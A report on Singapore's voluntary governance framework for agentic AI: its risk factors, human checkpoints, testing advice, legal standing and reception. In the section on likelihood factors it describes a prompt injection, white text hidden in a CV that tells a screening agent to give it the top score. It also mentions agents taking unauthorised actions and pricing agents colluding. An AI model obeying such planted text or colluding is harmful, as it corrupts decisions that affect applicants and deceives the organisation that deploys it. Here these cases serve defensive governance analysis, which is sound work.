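# Singapore's January 2026 Framework for Agentic AI: Reception and International Significance

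## What Singapore's framework for AI agents says

The Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI is voluntary guidance for organisations that use AI agents. An AI agent is software that plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal set by a user, and "agentic AI" refers to systems of one or more agents. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the state agency that promotes and regulates the country's digital and media industries, wrote the framework. Josephine Teo, the Minister for Digital Development and Information, launched it on 22 January 2026 at the World Economic Forum in Davos.

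In its launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) addressed the guidance to any organisation that wants to deploy agents, whether it builds or buys them. These organisations are deployers. IMDA asks very little of developers, the companies that train the underlying models. Nearly all of its advice concerns decisions that deployers can make themselves, such as which tools an agent gets and who has to approve its actions.

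The January text is version 1.0. IMDA replaced it on 20 May 2026 with version 1.5, which keeps the four main parts and adds case studies from companies.

### Agents, action-space and autonomy

An ordinary chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent uses the same kind of language model but can also act on other systems. MDDI (2025), answering a question in Parliament, gave sending emails and updating records as examples. An agent asked to arrange a meeting with a supplier would plan the steps itself, then check a calendar for free times, write to the supplier, read the reply and book a room.

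IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) breaks an agent down into its parts. The model does the reasoning. Instructions in ordinary language set the agent's role and limits, memory stores information from earlier exchanges or outside sources, and planning turns the goal into a series of steps. Tools let the agent act, for instance by writing to a file or making a payment. Protocols are shared technical conventions for communicating with tools and other agents. IMDA acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an agent, and it limits its advice to agents that run on language models.

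IMDA then distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of actions the agent may take, which follows from its tools and permissions. It depends, for example, on whether the agent can change a database or only read it, and whether it works in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment where a mistake affects nothing else), inside the company's own systems, or on outside services. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent decides for itself how to reach its goal. A company lowers an agent's autonomy by giving it a detailed procedure or having people approve its steps.

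An agent can have a lot of autonomy but a tiny action-space, as when a research agent decides for itself how to search a single archive. A payment agent that follows a fixed script has almost no autonomy, yet it can move the company's money. IMDA singles out "computer use" agents, which operate a browser and desktop as a person would, because their action-space includes almost everything a person could do at that machine.

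IMDA describes four levels of agent autonomy, defined by how much a human is involved. At the most restrictive level, "agent proposes, human operates", a person directs and approves every step. At the second, where agent and human collaborate, the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as writing to a database, and the person can take over at any time. At the third, "agent operates, human approves", the agent stops only at critical steps or failures, such as before deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. At the fourth, "agent operates, human observes", nobody approves anything while the agent works, though someone may audit its actions afterwards. IMDA does not tie the levels to particular kinds of task, so the deployer chooses which to use.

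### IMDA and its earlier frameworks

Singapore has issued guidance of this type since 2019. According to IMDA's *Singapore releases Asia's first Model AI Governance Framework* (2019), the government released the first edition of the framework at Davos on 23 January that year and invited companies to try it and comment. A second edition followed a year later. Both dealt with what officials now call traditional AI, meaning systems that classify, score or predict. Data Protection Report's *Singapore updates its Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) described the framework as voluntary and not legally binding. One of the framework's two guiding principles was that organisations should keep decisions made with AI explainable, transparent and fair.

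The second edition of the *Model AI Governance Framework* (2020), which IMDA issued with the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), already had a chapter on how far people should take part in decisions that AI supports. With a traditional system, a company could settle that question once for each type of decision, such as whether a loan officer or the software signs off a credit score. With an agent, the same question comes up at every step of a task, and often nobody knows the steps beforehand. Much of the 2026 framework is an attempt to deal with this problem.

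IMDA released a framework for generative AI, the models that produce text, images or code, in 2024. IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)* presents it as an expansion of the 2020 edition and names the AI Verify Foundation as co-publisher. The foundation is a not-for-profit that develops open-source tools for testing AI systems, and its *About the Foundation* describes it as a wholly owned subsidiary of IMDA. Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023) reports that Teo announced the foundation in June 2023 with seven "premier members" who set the direction of the testing tools: IMDA, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and Aicadium, which belongs to the Singapore state investor Temasek. Several of these companies sell AI systems, so IMDA drafts its guidance in regular contact with firms whose products it covers. This probably helps make the advice practical, but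 it is also a reason to read those firms' praise for it with some care.

Stephenson Harwood's *Launch of a new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* places the 2026 document in this line, which it traces back to Singapore's National AI Strategy of 2019. IMDA (2026) describes itself as a regulator that administers licences and codes of practice, but for AI it has so far preferred to publish advice, ask for comments and revise it.

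### Five harms, and what makes them worse

IMDA lists five kinds of harm that an agent can cause:

- erroneous actions, such as booking a medical appointment on the wrong date or writing flawed code
- unauthorised actions, such as going ahead where company policy calls for a person's approval
- biased or unfair actions, for instance in choosing suppliers, paying out grants or hiring
- data breaches, whether an attacker tricks the agent into revealing data or the agent fails to recognise the data as sensitive
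- disruption to connected systems, such as deleting a live codebase or flooding another service with requests

IMDA regards the underlying weaknesses as old ones. Agents inherit the security holes of ordinary software and the tendency of language models to hallucinate, or produce false statements that look sound. But an agent's hallucination can result in a wrong payment, not just a wrong sentence on a screen. Errors can also spread when several agents work together. In IMDA's example, one agent in a supply chain hallucinates an inventory figure, and the agents downstream order far too much or too little stock.

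Suppose a company in Singapore has 2,000 applications for 20 jobs. It buys an agent from a software vendor, which built it on another firm's language model. The agent opens each application in the company's recruitment database, compares it with the job description and scores it. It can also email applicants to invite them to an interview or reject them. The case is hypothetical, but IMDA uses each part of it as an example: hiring as an area where agents might act unfairly, human resources agents as a type that deals with users directly, and email to outsiders as an action that is hard to reverse.

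To judge whether a use is suitable for an agent, IMDA treats risk as combining impact (how bad the harm would be) and likelihood. It lists five factors that affect impact and three that affect likelihood. Access to external systems affects both.

| Factor | IMDA's contrast, lower risk first | The job-screening agent |
|---|---|---|
| Impact: tolerance of error | Summarising internal meetings; executing financial transactions | A mistake can cost someone a job |
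| Impact: sensitive data | Public information; customers' personal data | Reads CVs and employment histories |
| Impact: external systems | Internal or sandboxed tools; sending data to third parties | Sends email outside the company |
| Impact: scope of actions | Reading a database; writing to it | Reads applications, writes scores, sends messages |
| Impact: reversibility | Scheduling a meeting; emailing outsiders | Cannot recall a rejection |
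| Likelihood: autonomy | Following a set procedure; using its own judgement throughout | Depends on whether the company fixes the criteria |
| Likelihood: complexity | Pulling action points from a transcript; applying a nuanced policy | Weighs very different careers against one job description |
| Likelihood: external systems | A knowledge base that trusted staff maintain; the open web | Reads documents that strangers wrote |

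The last row is easy to overlook. Anyone can send a CV to the recruitment inbox, so an applicant could hide white text in one instructing the agent to give it the top score. This is a prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in material that a language model will read.

The screening agent falls on the riskier side of nearly every row. But IMDA supplies no weights, scores or cut-off, so two careful companies could fill in the same table and reach opposite decisions about whether to go ahead.

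### Bounding the risks upfront

IMDA groups its advice into four "dimensions". One of them, "assess and bound the risks upfront", covers risk assessment and ways to limit what an agent can do. IMDA's central recommendation here is to give an agent only the tools and data that its task needs. For example, a coding assistant may not need web search if it already has up-to-date documentation. If a task follows a known process, the company can write down that process and require the agent to follow it. The company should also have a way to take a malfunctioning agent offline, and it can run dangerous operations, such as executing code, in a closed environment.

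The screening agent would therefore have access to the applications for the open posts, the job description and an email tool, but not to a web browser or the payroll records, which it doesn't need. The company could also restrict the email tool to two fixed templates and to the address on each application. A hidden instruction in a CV might still distort a score, but it could no longer make the agent send one applicant's details to another. To find the routes such an instruction could take, IMDA recommends taint tracing, in which engineers map how untrusted data can travel through a system. Here they would follow the text of a CV from the upload page to the score and then to the outgoing message.

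IMDA also wants each agent to have a unique, recorded identity that ties its actions to a supervising agent, a person or a department. The record should show whether the agent acted on its own or on behalf of a particular user. As a rule of thumb, nobody should be able to give an agent greater permissions than they hold themselves, so a recruiter who cannot open salary files should not be able to give an agent access to them. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reported that Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, put the idea to Parliament in November 2026 as three questions: who the agent is, what it may do and who is accountable for it.

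IMDA acknowledges that the technology for managing agents' identities and access is unfinished. Most access-management systems are designed for one human user with fixed permissions. They work poorly when an agent serves several people with different rights, or creates other agents and delegates parts of its task to them. IMDA therefore offers its advice on identity as interim practice while the industry works on standards.

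IMDA lets the organisation decide whether the risk that remains after all this is tolerable, and nobody outside has to agree. This seems reasonable enough for an agent that tidies meeting notes. With the screening agent, however, the company decides what is tolerable, but the applicants bear most of the risk.

### Making humans accountable

Under IMDA's framework, deployers and the people who oversee agents for them remain accountable for what the agents do. This is difficult in practice because many parties are involved. IMDA suggests dividing the work inside the organisation: senior leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and test them, security staff look for weaknesses, and the employees who use them follow the rules and report faults. It recommends that contracts with suppliers cover security, performance and data protection, and that deployers check whether the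 product lets them keep control, for example by logging every tool call. If the screening agent has no such log, the company should look for another product or keep sensitive data away from this one.

The best-known device in this part of the framework is the human checkpoint, a point at which the agent has to stop until a person approves. IMDA names four occasions for it:

- high-stakes actions and decisions, such as editing sensitive data or a final decision in healthcare or law
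- irreversible actions, among which it counts permanently deleting data, making payments and sending communications
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- limits that users set for themselves, for instance on the size of a purchase

A rejection email cannot be taken back, so it is among the actions that call for approval on IMDA's list. The request for approval should be short and clear, without pages of raw logs. For the recruiter, it might consist of the proposed decision, the criteria the applicant failed to meet and the relevant lines of the CV.

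A checkpoint works only if the reviewer is paying attention. Automation bias is people's tendency to over-trust an automated system, especially one that has worked well so far, and IMDA expects it to get worse as agents become more capable. A recruiter who has agreed with the agent 300 times in a row will probably not read the next application closely. IMDA recommends training people to recognise typical failures, such as inconsistent reasoning or reliance on an outdated policy, and regularly auditing whether their oversight still works. Version 1.0 gives no measure for such an audit, but Version 1.5 of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond.

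IMDA's executive summary acknowledges a harder limit, that "continuous human oversight over all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale". In the recruitment example, spending two minutes on each of the 2,000 decisions would take the recruiter about 67 hours, and the agent would save much less work than the company hoped. The recruiter could finish in an afternoon by approving fifty at a time, but the approvals would then mean very little. IMDA proposes keeping human review for significant checkpoints and using automated monitoring for the rest. This is sensible where significant actions are rare. But in recruitment nearly every action matters a great deal to somebody, and IMDA does not say what to do when there are too many significant checkpoints for people to handle.

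### Technical controls, testing and monitoring

IMDA's technical advice covers agents from design to daily use. Its sample controls for the design stage include having the agent check its plan against the user's instructions, making tools accept only strictly formatted inputs, and letting the agent connect only to servers on an approved list. Version 1.0 does not rank these controls, though they differ considerably in strength. A tool that accepts only an applicant number and one of two templates enforces that limit whatever the model does. Having the agent check its plan is less reliable, because the check depends on the same model that may have made the mistake or absorbed a hidden instruction from a CV.

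Before deployment comes testing, and here IMDA departs furthest from habits formed on chatbots. Checking the final answer is not enough, because an agent can reach a good result by a bad route. Testers should look at the entire workflow:

- whether the agent completes the task accurately
- whether it follows procedure and seeks approval where it has to
- whether it calls the right tools, with the right permissions and inputs, in the right order
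- how it copes with errors and unusual cases

Under the framework, organisations should run tests many times with small variations, because an agent may behave differently on identical input. Where several agents work together, organisations should test the group as well as each agent. The test environment should resemble real use as closely as is safe.

The company with the screening agent might submit the same CV a hundred times under different names to see whether the score changes. It might also plant a hidden instruction in some files and check whether the agent follows it. It could run these tests with a dummy mail server, so that the agent can send emails as usual without any reaching applicants. Testing the whole workflow, rather than only the final ranking, would catch an agent that ranks every candidate correctly but sends the invitations to the wrong people.

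Test results can be hard to review because the record of one long task can be more than a person can usefully read. IMDA suggests using fixed automatic checks for structured steps, such as tool calls, and having people or other language models judge the free-form reasoning. At the framework's launch, IMDA promised fuller guidelines for testing agents. Chee (2026) reported in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* that a starter kit followed in October 2026.

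Tests can't cover every situation an agent will meet, so IMDA recommends a gradual rollout that starts with experienced users, vetted tools and low-risk internal systems. The company should keep monitoring and testing the agent after that. It can set alerts for particular events, such as an attempt to open a forbidden file, use statistical methods to spot odd behaviour, or have other agents monitor it. The response should fit the risk. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, but a serious one should halt the agent until someone has reviewed it. For a catastrophic failure, the company should have a way to shut the agent down and a fallback for its work. The employer in the example could begin with one vacancy and halt the agent automatically if it tries to send more than, say, 50 emails in an hour.

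### Enabling end users to act responsibly

The fourth dimension concerns end users. IMDA divides them into people who deal with an agent acting for an organisation, such as customers writing to a service desk, and employees who use agents in their own work.

Customers mainly need information. The organisation should tell them at the outset that they are interacting with an agent, and explain what the agent may decide and how it uses their data. It should also name a human contact for anyone who thinks the agent has malfunctioned or is unhappy with a decision. Employees should get the same information, plus training in how to instruct agents and how agents typically fail. IMDA also raises a concern that governance documents seldom mention, the loss of what it calls tradecraft, because agents tend to take over the entry-level tasks on which new staff learn the job. For example, a junior recruiter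 who has never read through a pile of CVs will be less able to notice when an agent is assessing them badly.

The advice leaves a gap for applicants. Someone who exchanges emails with the screening agent is clearly interacting with it and should be told so. But someone whom the agent scores without making contact, and who later gets a standard rejection under the recruiter's name, fits neither of IMDA's groups, because Version 1.0 has no category for people who are affected by an agent's decision but never interact with the agent. A cautious employer would inform every applicant anyway, but an employer that informed only those who corresponded with the agent could still argue that it had followed the text.

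### Legal standing

IMDA sets no penalty for ignoring the framework and names no statute in version 1.0. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

The wording is correspondingly soft. IMDA introduces the measures under each of the four dimensions with "organisations should consider", and uses "should consider" 14 times in all. A company that considered a measure, rejected it and noted the reason would have followed this recommendation. IMDA uses "should" alone even more often, and tends to do so for firmer points, such as defining checkpoints and testing before deployment. It uses "must" to express a duty only once, when it says that humans must remain accountable.

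Officials have sometimes sounded stricter than the framework. In May 2026, Sylvia Lim, a member of Parliament, asked how the government would ensure human accountability and what would turn this "voluntary code" into enforceable standards. MDDI (2026) answered that organisations should not allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review, a firmer statement than anything IMDA wrote about checkpoints. The ministry did not name anything that would trigger enforceable standards, but promised to keep monitoring.

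Binding rules come from existing law rather than the framework. Before the launch, MDDI (2025) told Parliament that broad laws already cover many of the risks of AI, among them the Broadcasting Act, the Workplace Fairness Act and the Personal Data Protection Act. In a later reply, MDDI (2026) added that courts can apply ordinary contract and tort law (tort covers civil wrongs such as negligence) where an AI system causes serious harm. A negligence claim would depend on how much care the deployer owed. When asked in August 2026 what standard of care applies to deployers whose agents act without human review, MDDI (2026) referred to the framework's call for controls in proportion to risk. A court might one day use the framework to judge whether a deployer took enough care, though the ministry did not say that it should.

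In July 2026, another member, Alex Yeo, asked whether the government would require meaningful human oversight of fully automated decisions, such as those on employment. MDDI (2026) did not commit to requiring it, but replied that employers who use AI tools must still meet the requirements for fair and merit-based employment in the Workplace Fairness Act, which it described as upcoming. The company with 2,000 applications will therefore have a legal duty to hire fairly, whatever software it uses. The company can still decide whether a recruiter reads each rejection before it goes out, although the government was reviewing its rules for more autonomous agents in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Cannot wait for others to tell us* (2026).

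## Responses at the launch and the claim to be first

IMDA's framework is voluntary, so its effect depends on whether companies want to follow it and whether their advisers recommend it. Most of the public response between January and April 2026 came from technology companies, law firms and journalists. Nearly all of it was favourable, and much of it repeated the ministry's launch statement.

### Technology companies

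MDDI printed one endorsement in its launch statement and referred readers to a factsheet for more. April Chin, co-chief executive of Resaro, called the framework "the first authoritative resource addressing the specific risks of agentic AI". Chin added that it laid foundations for AI assurance, the practice of checking that AI systems behave as intended. Resaro sells independent AI testing, according to Smart Cities World's *Singapore launches governance framework for agentic AI*. IMDA advises deployers to test agents before release and to keep testing them afterwards. In October 2026 it also announced an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). Chin may well be right about the framework, and a testing firm is well placed to judge the pages on testing, but Resaro had a commercial reason to welcome almost any official advice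 that companies should test.

Two much larger companies commented in Computer Weekly's *Singapore debuts world's first governance framework for agentic AI* (2026). Elsie Tan of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, said that agents will make decisions with real-world consequences, and that using them wisely takes human judgement and concrete mechanisms for visibility, containment and alignment built into the infrastructure. This fits IMDA's advice on logging agents' actions and limiting their tools. But IMDA writes mostly about decisions a deployer has to make, while Tan stressed platform features, which a deployer can buy from AWS.

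The government is also one of Tan's customers. In *Opening Address by MOS Jasmin Lau at AWS Public Sector Day Singapore*, Lau (2025) greeted Tan as the company's country manager for Singapore's public sector. Three months before the launch, Amazon (2025) announced an agreement with the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) to share intelligence and work together on incidents that affect systems of national importance. Teo, who launched IMDA's framework, also presented that agreement.

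Serene Sia, Google Cloud's country director for Singapore and Malaysia, called trust in agents a shared responsibility, then talked mainly about Google's own open standards, including the Agent2Agent Protocol for communication between agents and the Agent Payments Protocol. IMDA names Agent2Agent in version 1.0 as an example of a protocol, and suggests using standardised commerce protocols for agents' financial transactions. A deployer following this advice could easily end up using a Google standard.

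AWS, Google and Resaro probably commented on a draft before the launch. They fit Computer Weekly's description of the "major tech players and assurance providers" that IMDA consulted, and Chin's statement was ready on launch day. But Computer Weekly did not name the companies, and version 1.0 has no list of contributors. In version 1.5, IMDA thanks eight government agencies and 62 companies and other organisations from outside government, including these three, but that list covers feedback from before and after the launch, so it does not prove that all three commented on a draft. IMDA had certainly read AWS's published work, because it adapted its account of how several agents can work together from an AWS article.

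Two of the world's largest cloud companies and a specialist testing firm were willing to associate their names with the framework. This is some evidence that they did not expect the advice to hurt their business, since a company that did would more likely have kept quiet. But the framework was easy to endorse. IMDA asks little of the companies that supply models and platforms, and none of the three speakers said that their company would change a product or procedure because of the framework.

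### What law firms told their clients

Law firms publish notes on new government texts partly to inform clients and partly to win work. K&L Gates' *Singapore's New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (2026)* (2026) carries the label "Attorney Advertising". None of the eight firms discussed here appears in IMDA's acknowledgements, so they had no text of their own to defend, but they had an interest in presenting the framework as something that requires a lawyer.

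Several law firms made the framework sound stricter than it is. Withers' *Singapore's framework for agentic AI systems* (2026) refers to measures that organisations "must implement". Baker McKenzie (2026) told clients that the framework "requires" mechanisms for human oversight, and that they should "immediately" begin defining what their agents may do. Stephenson Harwood's *Launch of New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) begins its advice to organisations with "Prepare for compliance". K&L Gates acknowledged that the text is non-binding, but advised clients to prepare for regulatory scrutiny.

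IMDA's usual phrase is "should consider", which is softer than the lawyers' wording. But MDDI had already taken the firmer tone in its launch statement, which referred to measures that organisations "need to put in place". Rajah & Tann's *Supporting the Safe Adoption of Agentic AI* has almost the same phrase. Someone who read only the ministry's statement could reasonably have concluded that the measures were compulsory.

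#### Contracts with suppliers

Voluntary guidance can probably change practice soonest through contracts. Bird & Bird's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises including clear accountability provisions in contracts with outside parties. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* (2026) recommends settling how both risk and obligations are shared with parties such as model developers. Mayer Brown's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* (2026) repeats IMDA's list of subjects for these contracts to cover. Rajah & Tann offered to draft the clauses and plan the negotiations.

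Suppose a hospital buys a scheduling agent and the contract requires the supplier to log every tool call, as IMDA suggests. If the supplier fails to keep the logs, it is in breach of contract, even though the framework is voluntary.

This only works for a customer with some bargaining power. A clinic with five staff will usually have to accept a large vendor's standard terms, and none of the eight firms discussed that problem. IMDA advises deployers who find gaps in a contract to reconsider whether the risk is tolerable.

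#### Liability and reasonable care

The firms broadly agreed that existing law still applies. Mayer Brown, writing for AI developers who want to enter the Singapore market, noted that the country has no statute specifically on AI. It advised developers to comply with the Personal Data Protection Act by obtaining meaningful consent, collecting as little data as possible and keeping the data accurate. Banks face more pressure than most because the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the financial regulator, had already proposed guidelines on managing AI risk, which Bird & Bird pointed out also cover agents.

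Rajah & Tann discussed the unsettled questions in the most depth. One is how to divide liability among the companies that develop and deploy an agent. Another is how far an agent can bind its principal, the person or company it acts for. If a purchasing agent orders 10,000 units when the manager wanted 1,000, the contract may still bind the buyer. IMDA's principle that humans remain accountable doesn't settle this, because the buyer can be accountable for the agent's conduct in a general sense without owing the price of 10,000 units.

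Rajah & Tann also reported that clients were asking what level of autonomy would be legally reasonable for an agent and how much human oversight would be expected. No other firm came as close to asking whether a court might treat the framework as evidence of reasonable care, and none of the eight predicted that one would. The omission is significant because negligence law is one of the few ways guidance without penalties could acquire legal force.

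Either side in a lawsuit could cite the framework. Someone who lost money when an agent made an irreversible payment could cite IMDA's advice on human checkpoints and argue that a careful deployer would have set one. The deployer could reply that IMDA left that decision to deployers, and produce a memo showing that it had considered a checkpoint and decided against it. If a court accepted this reply, the framework would protect the deployer. When asked about the standard of care, the ministry referred to controls in proportion to risk in its August 2026 answer to Parliament, which slightly helps the claimant. Rajah & Tann expected the law to develop over the coming year as agents became more common.

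Bird & Bird gave the most practical advice, telling deployers to compare their current and planned agents with IMDA's risk factors, find the gaps and update their policies and training. Many companies will probably encounter the framework as a checklist from a lawyer. The notes are good evidence of what lawyers considered worth telling clients, but they contain no example of a client who had acted on the advice.

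### The press and independent commentators

The minister, Teo, made the frankest criticism in the early coverage. She told local reporters by video link from Davos that the framework was "still not as fully fleshed out as we would like it to be", according to The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026), a report from Singapore's Straits Times. Teo argued that stating some expectations was better than stating none while organisations were still designing their agent systems. Shared know-how would also help small and medium-sized companies, which cannot easily develop it alone.

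The Star reported that the government also hoped launching the framework at Davos would make international providers aware of what they should follow when serving clients in Singapore. *Singapore debuts agentic AI governance framework to manage growing risks* (Siew, 2026) quotes a Facebook post in which Teo wrote that Singapore maintains its sovereignty "by setting standards and assessing compliance". This is ambitious language for a voluntary framework, since a foreign vendor that ignores it breaks no rule. Siew, who edits the Singapore technology site Techgoondu, noted that the framework came without regulatory requirements and contrasted this with the European Union's tougher approach.

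The Star, Computer Weekly and Siew quoted no critics. Computer Weekly's section on industry reaction consisted of the statements from AWS, Resaro and Google Cloud. Trade outlets abroad and in the region relied heavily on the official announcement. Crowdfund Insider's *Singapore Launches Governance Framework for Agentic AI at Davos* (2026) and MARKETECH APAC's *Singapore unveils world first framework to govern agentic AI deployment* both included Chin's endorsement. None of this coverage included the views of a consumer group, a trade union or an independent researcher, although agents that screen job applicants or approve payments affect many people who have no say in their design.

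Some commentary did add analysis. Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI* (2026), a case study for public servants, explains that Singapore needed another document because its 2020 and 2024 frameworks had not anticipated AI that acts. The sharpest early assessment came from Chmura (2026), in *Agentic AI*, a commentary that the British think tank BISI published on 2 February. Chmura considered IMDA's limits and checkpoints important, but warned of "superficial compliance". Staff may approve many actions without examining them, and managers may gradually loosen controls to save time and money.

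IMDA also expects reviewers to become careless, but attributes this to automation bias and alert fatigue, the numbness that comes from too many warnings. Chmura's explanation includes cost pressure, which is harder to deal with. Training tired reviewers to look more closely is of little use if their company expects each of them to clear 400 approvals a day. Chmura also pointed to risks that no single deployer can manage, such as coordinated groups of agents infiltrating online communities and creating a false impression of public agreement. IMDA's advice is of little help against this because it addresses organisations that want their agents to behave well.

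Chmura thought it "likely" that major firms in the region would cite the framework in their internal policies within three months, and that regulators in areas such as banking would introduce rules specific to agents within a year. Chmura also saw a "realistic possibility" that a notable incident would lead to calls for stricter enforcement. The expectation of pressure on the voluntary approach has held up well, judging by the government's October review of its frameworks, which CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) also reported.

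### Was the framework the first of its kind?

MDDI announced the framework as the "first in the world to include a comprehensive guide for enterprises" on deploying agents responsibly. Many who repeated the claim dropped one or both of its qualifications, "comprehensive" and "for enterprises".

| Version of the claim | Who made it | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| First to include a comprehensive guide for enterprises | MDDI, repeated by Fintech News Singapore | Plausible, but depends on "comprehensive" |
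| First comprehensive governance framework for agents | K&L Gates, MARKETECH APAC | Plausible, with the same weakness |
| First governance framework specifically for agents | Baker McKenzie, Bird & Bird | No |
| First to be published globally | CMS | No |
| First state-backed framework for agents | Chmura | No |
| One of the first comprehensive policy responses | Withers | Yes |

A few writers attributed the claim to be first instead of stating it as fact. *Singapore unveils first model governance framework for agentic AI* (2026), from the regulatory news service MLex, reported the launch of "what it says is the world's first" such framework. SingaporeLegalAdvice's *What is the New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI?* (2026) similarly used the phrase "described as". Stephenson Harwood did not claim that the framework was the first.

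IMDA's own footnotes contain the best evidence against the broader versions of the claim to be first. In October 2025, the CSA had published a draft addendum on agents to its guidelines for securing AI systems. Computer Weekly reported that it contains practical controls for system owners and a method for mapping workflows to find where an attacker could get in. IMDA adapted its definition of agentic AI from this draft and refers readers to it for taint tracing and a fuller list of controls. Because the addendum was a consultation draft on security, it does not disprove the ministry's claim to have produced the first comprehensive guide.

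An earlier framework from within the Singapore government is a more serious problem for the claim. GovTech, the agency that builds the government's digital services, had already released its *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* for managing the risks of agents. Under it, an organisation begins with what a system can do. Some risks apply to every agent, and others only to agents with a particular capability, such as running code or modifying files. The framework then matches each risk with technical controls that reduce it to an acceptable level. It is meant to work across a large organisation, so that a team with a new agent can look up the relevant risks instead of starting from nothing.

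In *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at HLP (AI)*, Teo (2025) said on 22 October that GovTech had launched its framework that year to map the risks of agents and prescribe safeguards. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) described the framework in a December paper, *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*. Khoo and Foo work at GovTech. Teo launched IMDA's framework on 22 January 2026. Singapore's government therefore already had a public governance framework for agents, which refutes the claims that IMDA's was the first such framework or the first backed by a state.

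IMDA's framework is broader than GovTech's. GovTech calls its document a "technical governance framework" for safety and security risks, while IMDA's also covers the duties of senior leaders, contracts with suppliers, what to tell customers and how to preserve employees' skills. An engineer choosing controls for a coding agent could start with GovTech's framework, but a board deciding whether to allow agents in the finance department would get more from IMDA's. The ministry's claim to be first holds up because of this breadth, though nobody has defined how much a guide must cover to be comprehensive.

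Before January 2026, companies could also find advice from outside government. The World Economic Forum, which hosted the launch, had already published *AI Agents in Action* (2025) on the governance of agents, and IMDA took the distinction between action-space and autonomy from it. IMDA's reading list also includes a McKinsey playbook on deploying agents safely and an EY guide to building a risk framework for them. Some of this material addresses the same business readers as IMDA's framework, though the framework has official standing and covers more subjects than a typical consultant's guide.

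It is harder to establish whether another government had already published a guide of similar breadth, which would disprove the ministry's claim. IMDA cites no foreign government's guide to deploying agents, but this is weak evidence, since it was not compiling a history of the subject and had no reason to look for earlier guides.

Withers's wording, "one of the first comprehensive policy responses worldwide", is therefore the safest. The same note also repeated Chin's endorsement almost word for word and without attribution, adding only that the framework was the first authoritative resource on agents' risks "in Singapore". This narrower claim is harder to defend, because the CSA's draft and GovTech's framework both came from Singapore.

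## What companies reported from using the framework

At the launch in January 2026, MDDI invited organisations to comment on the framework and to send in case studies of their own agents. IMDA released version 1.5 on 20 May during ATxSummit, a technology conference in Singapore, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026). IMDA says this version draws on feedback from more than 60 companies. It has 14 case studies from companies and public bodies, plus one that IMDA wrote about an agent platform called OpenClaw. IMDA added one of the 14, from the drug company MSD, in the amendments of 5 June.

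Version 1.5 ends with a renewed call for feedback and case studies. IMDA asks whether the four dimensions are practical and whether it has overlooked any risks. Ideally, a case study should describe a real deployment that demonstrates one of the dimensions, so that other organisations can use it as an example of responsible practice. These criteria favour success stories over failures, such as an agent deleting a customer database, even though other deployers could learn a lot from them. IMDA also does not offer to publish cases anonymously.

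IMDA had earlier published two volumes of use cases to accompany its framework for traditional AI. The volumes featured MSD, DBS Bank, Google and Microsoft, and IMDA hoped they would "inspire other companies to do the same". IMDA also thanks all four companies as contributors in version 1.5.

### What changed in version 1.5

The main addition to IMDA's account of risk concerns systems in which many agents interact. IMDA now describes four problems in particular:

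- agent sprawl, in which an organisation creates agents faster than it can keep track of them, and old ones communicate badly with new ones
- miscoordination, in which agents on the same task interpret the user's intent differently and work towards different goals
- conflict, for example between a support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly and a revenue agent that blocks refunds above a threshold
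- collusion, in which agents behave as if they had an agreement although nobody told them to, as when rival companies' pricing agents observe each other and settle on higher prices

IMDA recommends limiting sprawl by issuing every agent's identity from one central system, which can then find and remove unneeded agents. It also recommends that agents share as little memory as possible and exchange structured messages instead of free text, so that one agent is less likely to pass an unintended instruction to another. This advice works inside one company, but collusion between companies is much harder to address. Each deployer sees only its own pricing agent, which may appear to be following the market. IMDA acknowledges that testing becomes harder once agents cross organisational boundaries. The Competition and Consumer Commission of Singapore, one of the eight agencies that IMDA thanks, is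 better placed than any single deployer to notice collusion.

For engineers, the most useful change is probably the new advice on choosing controls. IMDA now tells deployers to favor limits enforced by the surrounding system over instructions in a prompt. If an agent should never use a certain tool, the company should block the tool, because a model can misread an instruction and an attacker can override it. IMDA makes an exception for risks that are hard to capture in fixed rules, such as harmful content, which takes so many forms that another model may be the best detector.

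Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, described its payroll agent, which calculates salaries and arranges the monthly bank transfer without access to salary figures or account numbers. Sealed hardware holds that data and does the sensitive calculations, while the agent receives only reference codes. Before each run, the human resources director sets a ceiling for the total transfer, and the hardware blocks anything above it. Because the agent never receives salary figures, an instruction hidden in an expense claim could not make it reveal them.

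#### Watching the reviewers

The two measures of human oversight in version 1.5 are meant to catch automation bias. If people rarely overrule the agent, they may be rubber-stamping its proposals, and if they respond very quickly, they may have stopped reading them. For high-risk actions, the company can require a written reason before anyone approves or rejects. If nobody is available to approve, the system should refuse the action by default.

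These numbers are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because a recruiter who approves 299 of 300 proposals may be careless or may be working with a very good agent. The company could find out by slipping in a few proposals it knows are wrong, though IMDA does not mention this test. IMDA also suggests using data analysis to find "outlier" reviewers, whose decisions differ sharply from the norm. But if most of a team has stopped reading the proposals, this method could flag a reviewer who still reads them.

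#### Suppliers and updates

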